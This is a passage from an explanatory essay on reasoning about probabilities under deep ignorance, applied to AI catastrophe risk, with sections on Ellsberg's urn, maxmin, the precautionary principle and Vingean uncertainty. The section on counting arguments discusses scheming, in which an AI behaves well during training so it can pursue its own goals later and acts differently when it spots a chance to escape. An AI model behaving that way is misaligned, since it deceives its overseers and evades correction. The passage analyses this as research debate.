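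Cowen might instead be assuming that a claim without proof has a probability of zero. Alexander compares this to the start of the Covid pandemic, when he says doctors claimed there was no evidence that the virus could spread between people. Nobody had done the study, so there was also no evidence that it couldn't. If nobody has looked, the lack of a finding is equally probable whether the claim is true or false, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the prior unchanged. That prior is sometimes low for good reasons, and Alexander would doubt that an untested drug cures cancer because most things don't.

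### Why the answer depends on the list

The hundred-futures argument relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities between which we have no reason to choose get equal probability. Its main weakness is that the result depends on how we divide up the possibilities. Here are three ways to do it for someone who knows only that the starship is approaching:

| Possibilities | Number | Chance that we die |
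|---|---|---|
| The aliens kill us; they don't | 2 | 50% |
| They kill us; they help us; they ignore us; they are long dead | 4 | 25% |
| They kill us; 99 other stories | 100 | 1% |

The expected number of deaths is 50 times as high in the first row as in the last, though the observer knows the same things about the ship in both. She could also divide the possibilities the other way, into 99 methods of killing everyone and one story in which we survive, and get a 99% chance that everyone dies.

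We might hope that one list is the natural one. But some questions allow several equally natural choices, as in Bertrand's paradox, which *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, works through. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle so that its corners touch the circle, then draw a chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle, at random. How likely is this line to be longer than the triangle's sides? It depends on what we choose at random:

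- If we choose the two ends of the chord, the answer is 1/3. Turn the triangle so that one end is at a corner. The other end must then land on the third of the circle between the other two corners.
- If we choose a point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles, the answer is 1/2, because the point must be in the half of the radius nearer the centre.
- If we choose the chord's midpoint from anywhere inside the circle, the answer is 1/4. The midpoint must lie within a smaller circle with half the radius, which has a quarter of the area.

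All three calculations are correct, but each assumes that a different quantity is equally likely to take any of its values. The question has no single answer until someone says how the chord is drawn.

The principle of indifference seems obvious because it works for coins and dice. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) point out in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that it works for dice because people make them to land equally often on each side. If we treated every orientation of a die as equally likely, we would expect it to sometimes come to rest on a corner, which almost never happens. So we give each face a probability of 1/6 because of what we know about dice.

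The philosopher Michael Huemer, whom Belrose and Pope quote, says that the usual response to the paradoxes is to reject the principle. He would keep it but apply it only to the facts that explain the others. In the starship example, that might mean spreading our probabilities over the aliens' motives, since motives explain actions. This would rule out some lists, but we would still have to decide how finely to divide the motives.

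### Does total ignorance mean 50%?

Alexander says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. His example is the nonsense question "are bloxors greeblic?" He says anyone who gives a different figure is relying on more than uncertainty and needs to make a specific case for it.

Answering 50% to one meaningless question does no harm, but it can't be a general rule. Suppose we learn that every bloxor is exactly one of greeblic, snarvic or plommic. We still don't know what the words mean, so the rule would give each of the three possibilities 50%, and the probabilities would add up to 150%. We could give each a third instead, but then we are relying on a list again. In a language with one word for "snarvic or plommic", the list would have only two items, and "greeblic" would get 50% instead of a third.

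Alexander's objection to the hundred futures also applies to his own 50% rule. "The aliens kill us" and "the aliens don't kill us" aren't equally specific, because the second covers everything from trade to an empty ship. When he discusses the starship, he says he isn't sure which base rate to use but won't jump to zero, and he doesn't give 50%. He is right that Cowen needs to argue for "distant possibility", but Alexander would also need to argue for 50%.

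A commenter on *Counting arguments in AI safety* asked its author whether, before seeing any evidence, we should think it 50% likely that a superintelligent AI will spend its time building anime "catgirls". The author said no, and suggested that deep ignorance may not justify any single probability. The commenter replied that bets reveal probabilities. The author would presumably accept a bet that paid a billion dollars if superintelligence didn't kill everyone and cost one cent if it did, supposing the bet could be settled either way. But if someone who cares only about expected winnings accepts that bet, it shows only that she thinks the chance of survival is more than about one in 100 billion, which is compatible with almost any opinion about AI.

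### Two base rates for one event

Base rates come from experience, but they may not settle how dangerous something is, because everything belongs to many classes, and those classes may have very different records. Suppose one in 1,000 visits to a house with a spaniel ends in a bite, compared with one in 20 visits to a house with a guard dog. If a farmer keeps a spaniel as a guard dog, it is unclear which figure a visitor should use. This is called the reference-class problem.

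Alexander shows that the base rate of disaster for advanced AI depends heavily on what AI is compared with. He counts about a hundred major inventions since agriculture, none of which killed humanity, so the base rate for major inventions is about 0%. He also counts about a dozen intelligent species that gave rise to a more intelligent successor, and says the successor wiped out its predecessor every time, so the base rate for more intelligent successors is about 100%. Users of the rationalist forum LessWrong call arguing over which comparison to use "reference class tennis" and advise against it.

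Averaging the two rates doesn't help much. If someone gives a weight of *w* to the successor species and 1 − *w* to the inventions, her estimate is:

*w* × 100% + (1 − *w*) × 0% = *w*

Her estimate is therefore just her opinion about how much AI resembles a new species rather than a new invention.

Both records are also weaker than they look. If an invention had killed everyone, nobody would be left to count it, so survivors would find a record of zero whatever the true rate. And a species that gradually evolves into another disappears without anybody wiping it out. No earlier species designed its successor or could test it first, either. Alexander offers the second rate only as a counter to the first, so he needn't defend it. We should choose between classes by asking what causes the harm. If the spaniel's owner has trained it to attack strangers, the guard-dog figure is the better guide,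 because guard dogs get their record from that kind of training. For AI, this means looking at how the systems work and what they can do, which is the kind of argument Cowen wanted to avoid.

### What is left of Cowen's case

The most defensible version of Cowen's argument is that persuasive stories about destruction are easy to produce, so the existence of one is weak evidence of danger. Suppose that clever people would produce a persuasive story of doom for 95% of the technologies that really would destroy us and for 90% of those that wouldn't. Hearing such a story would then have a likelihood ratio of about 1.06, and should raise a 1% probability of doom to less than 1.1%. Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, has similar worries about which arguments people discover and spread, and about long chains of reasoning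 that use imperfect concepts. He is uneasy about estimates such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070, but he still considers the risk important.

An argument with many steps can be weak even if each step is likely to be right. If an argument has nine steps, and each has a 90% chance of being right given the ones before it, the whole argument has a 39% chance of being right, which is still substantial. With 60% per step, the chance is about 1%. But the conclusion can be true even if the argument for it fails, so these figures are not the probability of disaster unless disaster could happen only in the way the argument describes.

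Alexander's reply doesn't refute this version, because he criticises inferences from uncertainty, not doubts about particular arguments. He also doesn't answer Cowen's claim that there is no calm to preserve. According to the episode description quoted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), Cowen also thinks that people who fear AI must make a more convincing case, and that they are too willing to give the state more power to reduce an uncertain risk.

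But discounting the arguments for doom only returns us to our prior estimate of the danger. If that estimate comes from past inventions, the case for safety depends on whether AI is enough like them. Hopeful stories should be discounted too, since people selling a product can easily describe its benefits. And Cowen's own remark about destroying and creating suggests that destruction is easy to describe partly because it is easy to bring about. If so, the ease of describing it isn't purely a bias.

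### Counting arguments for danger

People who fear AI sometimes count possibilities too. They argue that a superintelligent AI could have any of a vast number of goals, only a few of which are compatible with our survival, so it will probably have a deadly one unless we have good reason to expect a safe one. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) makes a related point, which it calls the "Anna Karenina principle", that there is only one way to specify the right goal for an AI and many ways to get it wrong. Counting goals would settle the matter if they were all equally likely, but the starship example showed that this kind of assumption can mislead us.

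Belrose and Pope criticise a version of the argument that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out in a report on *scheming*, in which an AI behaves well in training so that it can pursue its own goals later. In this version, a model that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to score well in training, but a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, since it will behave well for strategic reasons. There are "more" possible schemers, so we should expect training to produce one. Carlsmith relies more on a looser version, in which there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless something about training rules it out. He admits that this looser version is "not especially principled".

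Belrose and Pope answer with a parody. A neural network *overfits* when it gets its training examples right but fails on new ones. There are far more ways to overfit than to learn the real pattern, so by the same reasoning networks should nearly always overfit. Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 ways to assign an answer to every pair, a number with about 430 million digits. The number of assignments that match the answers to 992 training problems still has about 430 million digits, and nearly all of these assignments are useless on new problems. Yet real networks learn to add. Ordinary training doesn't find the bad solutions, even though networks can represent them. Other researchers showed this by deliberately training networks that were nearly perfect on the training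 examples and no better than chance on new ones.

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, SE Gyges compares counting arguments to a creationist argument that working proteins are too rare for evolution to find. Evolution modifies proteins that already work rather than picking at random from all possible ones. The proteins for seeing red and green, for example, are about 96% similar. AI developers likewise start from human data and earlier systems. Gyges concedes that developers could still reach a disastrous result if they were careless.

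These objections show that counting possible goals doesn't establish how probable each one is, but they don't show that training favours safe goals. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Rejecting the principle of indifference isn't enough to justify such a low number, so they need their further claims about training. One is that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply when it sees a subtle sign that it can escape. Carlsmith agrees that evidence of this kind could make scheming quite unlikely, even if counting was enough to worry someone who knew nothing about how training works.

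In the discussion below the essay, Steven Byrnes and others defended a version that weights goals by simplicity instead of treating them all as equally likely. It uses a *measure*, a rule for how much each possibility counts. Suppose we write an AI's goal as a string of bits and choose each bit by tossing a coin. A goal that takes *k* bits to write has a probability of 2^−*k*, so one goal of 10 bits has a probability of 1/1,024, slightly more than 1,000 goals of 20 bits put together. Many settings of a network's internal numbers produce the same simple function, so simple patterns that carry over to new cases get more weight. This measure therefore avoids the parody's false prediction.

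The defenders argue that most of the probability still goes to goals we wouldn't want. According to one reply, leaving a goal open and letting random bits fill it in takes fewer bits than specifying helpfulness. The reply assumes an AI already capable of strategic deception, and concedes that counting arguments would be negligible evidence if scheming weren't a serious possibility for other reasons. It also concedes that deception takes extra computation, which counts against scheming if training favours fast programs.

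Another participant asked what counting the possibilities contributes once simplicity determines how likely each one is. Most lottery tickets lose, so any one ticket will probably lose, but this inference works only because every ticket has the same chance. If a biased coin has come up heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, we can be confident that it lands heads about 60% of the time, even though nearly all possible guesses about its bias are wrong. The same participant cited an experiment in which an AI learned to run to the right in a video game instead of collecting the coin, because the coin was always at the right-hand end during training. Putting the coin in random places in a couple of per cent of the training runs fixed this. Countless odd rules would also have fitted the new training runs, but the AI learned the intended one.

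Measures based on simplicity can also favour safety. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a proposed AI that would infer theories from data is unlikely to adopt one with a hidden agenda, because longer theories have lower priors. An agenda that adds 10 bits to a theory divides its prior by 1,024. The two arguments are compatible because one is about an agent's goals and the other is about explanations of data. But we can't tell from a preference for short descriptions whether AI is dangerous unless we know what is being described and how the system is made.

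*Counting arguments in AI safety* accepts that a count gives some evidence, but less the further it is from how developers actually train AI. In the comments, its author points out that evolution easily produces legs, even though only a tiny share of the possible sets of DNA for organisms at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce them. He thinks we don't know how hard it is to build a selection process that reliably produces AI that won't kill us. The commenter who raised the catgirls illustrated his own view with made-up numbers. He started with an extremely small chance that a random superintelligent network would be friendly, and his beliefs about how developers train AI accounted for nearly all of the increase to about 50%.

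*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reports that informal arguments from misaligned goals have failed to persuade opponents, and that a growing number of theorists have instead tried to prove that AI agents will seek power. If such a proof shows only that most goals lead to power-seeking, we still need a reason to think that training will probably produce one of those goals. That reason would have to come from knowledge of AI and how people build it. Such knowledge could be alarming or reassuring, but ignorance by itself gives us no reason to be alarmed or reassured.

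## Is caution rational when nothing is known?

If ignorance doesn't determine a probability of harm, it isn't a reason to think harm is likely, but it may still be a reason to be careful. Someone who can't tell how likely a disaster is might guard against it simply because it would be so bad. Kuhn argued for caution in this way, and the objections to counting possibilities don't refute his argument. The classic argument for such caution uses bets on coloured balls.

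### Ellsberg's urn

An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random. Ellsberg asked people whether they preferred bet A or bet B, and then whether they preferred C or D. A winning bet pays $100.

| Bet | Wins on | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A | red | 1/3 |
| B | black | between 0 and 2/3 |
| C | red or yellow | between 1/3 and 1 |
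| D | black or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people chose A over B and D over C, so both times they took the bet whose chances they knew.

No single set of probabilities fits these choices. Suppose the chooser gives red, black and yellow the probabilities *r*, *b* and *y*, and always takes the bet she thinks more likely to win. If she prefers A to B, then *r* > *b*. If she prefers D to C, then *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, so *b* > *r*, which contradicts the first inequality. How much she values money makes no difference, because the prize is the same in every bet.

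The choices also break the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle: if two options have the same result in some event, that event should not affect the choice between them. A and B both lose if the ball is yellow. C and D are the same bets, except that both win on yellow. Anyone who prefers A to B should therefore prefer C to D. Savage had used this principle, with several others, to prove that a rational person acts as if she had a probability for every event.

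Ellsberg found the same pattern with two urns of 100 balls, one with 50 red and 50 black and the other with an unknown mix. Most people didn't care which colour they bet on, but for either colour they preferred to draw from the urn with the known mix. Many still preferred to bet on red from that urn when it held only 49 red balls. They were willing to accept somewhat worse odds to avoid the unknown urn, but would switch to it if the odds became bad enough.

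Ellsberg's evidence was informal, since he mostly asked people what they would do. Some economists, including Gérard Debreu and Paul Samuelson, kept to Savage's rules. Others broke them, thought it over and decided to keep breaking them. Savage himself was in this group when Ellsberg last tested him. Ellsberg thought such people could not be dismissed as irrational, and admitted to being one of them.

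*How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, by Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, reports that later experiments have generally confirmed his prediction for gains, but that in some studies people preferred the unknown chances when they stood to lose. This exception matters because dangers are possible losses. In their own experiment, the three varied the chance of drawing red to find the point at which people no longer minded which bet they had. To their surprise, the principle of indifference predicted the answers better than the rival theories did, and dislike of ambiguity was only a secondary effect.

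### Acting on the worst reasonable estimate

Ellsberg suggested what the people who chose A and D might be doing. Such a person has a best estimate of the probabilities, perhaps one third for each colour, but she doesn't trust it much. She therefore also asks how badly each bet might do if the estimate is wrong, considering only probabilities that her evidence leaves reasonable. If *c* is her confidence in her best estimate, from 0 to 1, she gives each bet a score:

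score = *c* × (expected winnings on her best estimate) + (1 − *c*) × (lowest reasonable expected winnings)

| Bet | Best estimate | Lowest | Score if *c* = 1/4 | Score if *c* = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $33 | $33 | $33 | $33 |
| B | $33 | $0 | $8 | $25 |
| C | $67 | $33 | $42 | $58 |
| D | $67 | $67 | $67 | $67 |

She chooses A and D at either level of confidence. A few sample draws from the urn might raise her confidence from 1/4 to 3/4, and the gaps between the bets would then shrink.

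Ellsberg imagined a follower of Savage complaining that she counts the worst possibilities twice, because her best estimate already allows for them. She replies that her estimate is based on very little. She would rely on it if she were betting pennies, but for higher stakes she also wants to know how much she might reasonably expect to lose. Ellsberg called her conservative rather than pessimistic, since she doesn't expect the worst. Her preference for A over B is therefore no evidence that black balls are scarce. Similarly, a person may reasonably avoid an unpredictable thing without any reason to believe it will do harm.

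Gilboa and Schmeidler made this kind of caution precise in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (working paper 1986, journal article 1989). A *maxmin* chooser has a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. She works out the expected utility of each option (its average value to her) under every distribution in the set, then picks the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. Ellsberg's score is a special case. With *c* = 1/4, it gives the same results as maxmin with the chance of black limited to between 1/12 and 7/12.

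Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that people act like maxmin choosers exactly when their preferences meet certain conditions. Most of these are standard, but two are distinctive:

- *Uncertainty aversion*: if she likes two bets equally, she likes a mixture of them at least as much. Take the urn with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. If she tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on, her chance of winning is exactly 1/2 whatever the urn holds, so the mixture protects her against a bad mix.
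- *Certainty independence*: if she prefers one bet to another, she still does after both have been mixed in the same proportion with the same sure prize. Savage's approach requires this for mixtures with any bet, and so leaves no room for a preference for hedging.

The rule can disagree with expected utility about an ordinary danger. A museum is sending a $100,000 vase abroad and can use either of two carriers that charge the same fee. The familiar one breaks 2% of similar shipments. The new one has no record. The museum's best estimate of its breakage rate is 1%, but the museum can't rule out a rate as high as 10%.

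| Carrier | Expected loss on best estimate | Highest reasonable expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| New | $1,000 | $10,000 |

The museum hires the new carrier if it minimises its expected loss, and the familiar one if it follows maxmin. With Ellsberg's score, it should hire the new carrier only if its confidence in the 1% estimate is more than 8/9.

The result depends on taking 10% as the new carrier's highest reasonable breakage rate. If that rate were 1.5%, maxmin would also favour the new carrier. If the museum knew nothing about the new carrier, the rate could be anything up to 100%, with an expected loss of $100,000. Under maxmin, the museum would then have to choose the familiar carrier even if that carrier broke 99 of every 100 loads. If both carriers were completely unknown, they would tie. So maxmin gives a person who knows nothing either absurd advice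 or none. To get sensible advice, she needs evidence about harm that lets her exclude some probabilities of harm as unreasonably high. Ellsberg didn't intend his rule for complete ignorance, which he considered rare or non-existent.

The top of a range may be no easier to justify than a single estimate. The usual argument for ranges is that any precise number would be arbitrary when we know so little. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, a reply to DiGiovanni's version of this argument, grants that the intuition has force but expresses less confidence in the argument's premises than in the claim that, for example, starting a nuclear war would be bad. The same objection also applies to the ends of a range, since the museum may be as unsure why it chose 10% rather than 12% as why it chose 1%. Ellsberg thought the worst case could be the firmer figure, because someone's best guess might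 change almost hourly with her mood. That may be true of an urn, where the number of balls sets the limits, but new carriers have no such limits.

### Refusing free information

Maxmin choosers can also change their plans midway. Suppose one of them thinks the urn could contain any number of black balls from 0 to 60. She prefers D, with expected winnings of $67, to C, whose expected winnings could be as low as $33. Before she places her bet, someone offers to draw the ball and tell her for free whether it is yellow.

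If the ball is yellow, C and D both win, so it doesn't matter which she takes. If it isn't, C wins on red and D wins on black. The chance of red is then at least 1/3, because there are 30 red balls and at most 60 black ones, while the chance of black could be zero. C now guarantees her expected winnings of at least $33 and D guarantees nothing, so she switches to C.

If she foresees this, she will see that listening has the same effect as swapping D for C, which lowers her guaranteed expected winnings from $67 to $33. By her own rule, she should refuse the information and even pay up to $33 to avoid it. Someone who maximises expected utility never faces this problem, because free information can't make her expect to do worse.

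Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, take such behaviour as a reason to deny that the usual choices in the urn case are rational. They add that people who make these choices can be swayed by irrelevant sunk costs, money they have already spent and can't recover. They say most economists would call both kinds of behaviour absurd. People who keep to their plans may still be averse to information. Li (2015) studied people who care about how information reaches them and whose choices over time are consistent. He proved that they dislike partial information exactly when their preferences have a property he calls *event complementarity*, which is closely related to ambiguity aversion in the best-known models.

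Defenders reply that there are good reasons for the strange behaviour. Siniscalchi argues in *Two out of three ain't bad* that a person who refuses free information is weighing its value, which is positive even under ambiguity, against the value of commitment. If she could commit to D before hearing about the ball, the news would do her no harm. A dieter might likewise prefer not to hear that there is cake in the kitchen, because he knows he would eat it. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended another solution, making the best plan at the start and sticking to it. But then, after hearing that the ball isn't yellow, she would have to take D even though her rule now favours C, merely because the ball might have been yellow.

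These replies explain her behaviour, but it still has a drawback. The drawback could be serious when the danger is new, because a test is often the only way to narrow the range of probabilities that makes her cautious.

### Feeling uneasy and having a reason

People feel uneasy about the unpredictable, but that doesn't settle whether they should. *Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans* (de Berker, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which 45 people guessed whether there was a snake under whichever of two rocks appeared on a screen. Each snake came with a painful electric shock, whatever they had guessed. Over 320 trials, the chance of a snake under each rock varied between 10% and 90%, and the two rocks' chances always added up to 100%. The participants rated their stress 65 times. The researchers modelled each person's learning to estimate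 her uncertainty about the next shock, which was highest when she thought its chance was 50%. This uncertainty predicted stress better than surprise or uncertainty about the odds themselves, though the link was modest. If the two rocks appeared equally often, the average chance of a shock was always 50%, so people found the less predictable periods more stressful even though they could expect just as many shocks. But unpredictability and fear don't always go together. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic described how people rated 81 hazards. "Unknown" risks, such as new ones with invisible or delayed effects, formed a separate dimension from "dread" risks, such as uncontrollable and catastrophic ones. How risky people thought a hazard was, and how strictly they wanted governments to regulate it, depended mainly on dread.

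### The precautionary principle

The *precautionary principle* applies caution under uncertainty to public policy. Governments adopted a weak version in the Rio Declaration at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under this version, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. It only rules out uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing, and it applies only where there is already a threat. Strong versions prohibit an activity until somebody has shown that it is safe, which would make unpredictability alone a reason to stop.

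The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong version of the precautionary principle forbids both action and inaction. A government that bans nuclear power may end up burning more coal. Holding back a new drug protects patients from unknown side effects, but people the drug would have saved may die. Nobody has shown that either the drug or the delay is safe, so a government that took the principle literally could neither approve the drug nor hold it back. Sunstein thinks people miss this because they look at only some of the risks, often those of doing something new. Ellsberg noticed that his own rule has a similar bias. It tends to favour familiar practices, perhaps even very risky ones, over innovations whose effects are ambiguous, although people's confidence in the familiar may be self-deception.

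In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tries to rescue the principle by limiting it. He would allow *maximin*, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, only under certain conditions. He takes three of them from the political philosopher John Rawls:

- The people deciding have no reliable probabilities.
- They care little about anything they might gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
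- The other options could have outcomes that they can't accept.

Gardiner adds that the outcomes must be realistic.

The unexploded shell in the farmer's field passes this test. The farmer doesn't know how likely it is to go off, he has little to gain by moving it himself rather than calling the army, and moving it could kill him. An explosion is realistic because artillery shells contain explosive. Now suppose he ploughs up a sealed biscuit tin. He can't give a reliable probability that it contains a bomb, he doesn't much care what else is in it, and a bomb would kill him. Only the realism requirement lets him treat the tin differently from the shell, and he can apply it only because he knows something about shells and biscuit tins.

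The philosopher Daniel Steel answers Sunstein's objection more directly in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He requires precautions to be proportionate by two standards. *Consistency* means that the version of the principle that supports a precaution must not also rule it out. *Efficiency* means that, among consistent precautions, we should prefer those with less harmful side effects.

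To apply the principle, we must say how bad an outcome has to be and how much evidence there has to be for it. One possible standard is that scientists know of a plausible way the activity could cause a catastrophe. If releasing a chemical meets this standard and banning it doesn't, the ban passes the test of consistency. But if any imaginable catastrophe is enough, the ban fails too, because anyone can make up a story in which it leads to disaster. The evidence must therefore show more than that a catastrophe is conceivable.

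Advocates of caution are right that a threat can be credible without being probable. Someone who knows how a thing could cause a catastrophe may have good reason to take precautions even if she can't say how likely the catastrophe is. But her reason comes from what she knows about the thing, not from her inability to predict it. An argument for caution about AI systems with unknown goals would likewise need a credible account of how such systems could do serious harm.

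### Knightian norms

When an event has no precedent, people can also disagree about how to report its probability. Richard Ngo's *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023) describes two conventions. Under *inside view norms*, people report what their own understanding of the subject implies. Under *Knightian norms*, they adjust that figure for gaps or mistakes they can't identify. Suppose someone can't imagine any plausible future in which humans and aliens cooperate. Under Knightian norms, she might still put the chance of cooperation at 10%, 20% or 30%, but not close to zero.

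Ngo thinks such adjustments make sense because the hardest part of thinking about the distant future is often finding the right question. A question may be ambiguous. If someone a century ago had asked whether humans would be extinct in 1,000 years, it would be unclear how to count a future in which everyone is digital. A question may also be confused, like asking how much phlogiston weighs. Or the questioner may be unable to conceive of the true answer. Two hundred years ago, people wondering whether physics would be the fastest-moving science in 2023 could hardly have thought of computer science.

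Ngo's main concern is that people who follow different conventions misunderstand each other. If one person says that AI has a 90% chance of wiping out humanity, another may object that nobody can predict the future that well, and they never discuss the reasons for the estimate. Ngo says this kept happening in his debate with Yudkowsky. He recommends saying something like "I see vanishingly few plausible paths by which we survive". Listeners can examine that claim regardless of how much Knightian uncertainty they think is appropriate.

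Knightian uncertainty is supposed to be unquantifiable, but Ngo would estimate it from the kind of evidence behind a view, such as how long someone has thought about the subject and how many successful predictions they have made. A commenter pointed out that this treats Knightian uncertainty like any other uncertainty, and preferred to call it "model error". Ngo had mixed feelings about the term "Knightian uncertainty", because it suggests that nobody can reduce the uncertainty. He kept it as a name for a group of disagreements that often stop people from discussing AI.

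If it is ordinary model error, we can calculate with it. Suppose that someone's model gives a 90% chance of extinction, and she puts the chance that the model is sound at 70%. In the other 30% of cases, she has to fall back on what she would believe without the model:

| Chance of extinction if the model is unsound | Overall chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| 1% | 63.3% |
| 50% | 78% |
| 95% | 91.5% |

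Ngo concedes that in practice people, including himself, often count the whole Knightian share against whichever side they think has the burden of proof, which he calls unprincipled. In this example, someone who put the burden on those predicting extinction would treat an unsound model as certain survival and get a 63% overall chance of extinction. Someone who put it on the other side could treat an unsound model as certain extinction and get 93%.

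He also thinks Knightian uncertainty often makes little difference to what we should do, because it is hard to act on possibilities we can't conceive of. Someone who thinks there is a lot of it should prepare more for the unexpected, but the best strategy is usually the one our models support. Another commenter wanted people who appeal to Knightian uncertainty to explain why a particular subject is unpredictable, as one can for pinball. Nobody can predict the ball's path beyond a certain number of bounces, though a skilled player can still keep it in play by watching and reacting.

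A third commenter expected many of his ideas about how AGI will develop to be wrong. This made him more pessimistic, because it seems hard to align a system when we can't predict even basic things about it. The reply was that doubting our models doesn't protect us from a bad outcome unless our prior is reassuring. The same reasoning implies that these doubts should alarm us only if our prior is already alarming.

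## How independent evidence of danger changes the picture

A prior is usually alarming because of something we know about the source of the surprises. Two chess opponents can be equally hard to predict, move by move, and still have very different chances of beating us.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on a reference site that covers AI alignment, describes two chess opponents. One is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Suppose a club player faces it and assigns a probability to every legal move before each of its turns. She doesn't need any skill for her probabilities to match how often the moves are played. If there are 20 legal moves and she gives each of them 5%, exactly one of the 20 will be played, which is 5% of them. The other opponent is RandomBlue, an imaginary program that picks each move at random,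 using the probabilities she would have given Deep Blue's moves in the same position.

She is now equally unsure what each program will play next, so their moves have the same entropy for her on every turn. But she expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

A simplified game shows how this can happen even though the moves determine who wins. On each of ten turns, the program chooses between a sound move and a blunder, and she can't tell which is which. She gives each move 50%, so the program's ten choices have an entropy of 10 bits for her, whichever program she is playing. Deep Blue can tell the moves apart and always plays the sound one. RandomBlue blunders half the time, so its chance of getting through all ten turns without a blunder is 1 in 1,024. Her probabilities for each move don't capture how the program's choice depends on facts about the position that she can't work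 out. Arbital attributes this gap to our lack of *logical omniscience*, meaning that we know the rules of chess but not everything that follows from them.

A surprising move also means opposite things depending on which program plays it. If Deep Blue plays a move that she thought unlikely, she should expect to do worse than before. The move she expected may have been worse than she thought, but Deep Blue chose the surprising move over every other move too, so it is probably better than she thought. If RandomBlue plays an unlikely move, it has randomly picked one that she had good reason to rate as poor, so she can expect to win sooner.

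Now suppose she doesn't know which program she is playing. She loses 95% of her games to the strong one and 5% to the random one. If *p* is the probability that her opponent is strong:

chance of losing = 0.95*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)

Suppose also that a very surprising move raises her chance of losing to the strong program from 95% to 98% and lowers her chance of losing to the random one from 5% to 2%.

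| Probability that the opponent is strong | Chance of losing | Chance of losing after a surprising move |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 12% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 86% | 88% |

The surprising move doesn't help her tell the programs apart, because both were equally likely to play it. Its likelihood ratio is 1, which leaves *p* unchanged. So the same move is good news for someone who began at 10%, bad news for someone who began at 90%, and neither for someone who began at 50%. But if her position collapses over the next few turns, she will have learned a lot about her opponent.

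The less she understands, the weaker RandomBlue is. Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* describes a similar opponent, a program that imitates Kasparov by choosing moves at random, using the probabilities Yudkowsky assigns to Kasparov's moves. Yudkowsky expected it to play an occasional dreadful move that Kasparov never would. A commenter objected that the program could play such a move only if Yudkowsky had given it some probability. But a weak player who is honest about his ignorance has to give some probability to dreadful moves, because he can't identify them all. Another commenter suggested letting Kasparov supply the probabilities for his own moves, and expected this imitation to be extremely strong. If Kasparov could solve chess, the imitation would play as well as he did.

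### When the strong player makes a random move

During the 1997 match, Deep Blue seems to have behaved like RandomBlue for one move. Nautilus' *Why the Chess Computer Deep Blue Played Like a Human* (2014) takes the story from a book by Feng-Hsiung Hsu, one of the programmers. Outside analysts couldn't agree whether the move was weak or subtly strategic. The programmers eventually found that a bug had stopped the computer from choosing the move it had calculated to be best. According to The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, Kasparov thought the move was deep strategy and was supposedly so shaken that he played too cautiously for the rest of the match. The effect on his play is hard to establish, and the two accounts disagree on when the programmers fixed the bug.

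Kasparov had excellent reasons to think his opponent was strong, and a surprise from a strong opponent is bad news on average. But some of the opponent's strange moves may be mistakes. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a bug spoils one move in 100, that half of the spoiled moves look bad to a grandmaster, and that 1% of the intended moves look bad too. Out of 10,000 moves, 50 spoiled ones and 99 intended ones will look bad. A grandmaster who treats every bad-looking move as deep strategy will be wrong about a third of the time, even though the bug spoils only 1% of all moves.

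### Knowing the outcome without the moves

Arbital calls the club player's state of mind when she faces Deep Blue *Vingean uncertainty*. In this state, we are less confident about exactly what an intelligent agent will do but more confident about how things will end. The term is named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about a human with artificially amplified intelligence. His editor rejected it, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write that story.

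Anyone who could predict every move Deep Blue makes could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. So when the programmers built a better player than themselves, they could not predict its every move, though they still knew it would try to win. This argument doesn't apply to very simple games such as noughts and crosses. Anyone who has learned perfect play there already knows all the good moves, and greater intelligence can't produce better ones.

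Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* argues that even when we can't predict a clever player's moves, our belief that he is clever helps us predict who will win. The example is a game between Kasparov and an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky doesn't play well enough to tell the two apart. To guess either player's next move, he could only look for the best move he can see, so his guesses would be the same for both. But he thinks a Kasparov win is more likely than a draw or a win for Mr. G, and the result can prove him wrong.

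In Yudkowsky's other example, a local friend drives him to the airport in a strange city. He can't predict at any intersection whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight, but he is confident that they will arrive. He would be just as confident if the friend lived in a different part of town. He only needs to know that the friend wants him to catch his flight, can plan a route, and knows the city.

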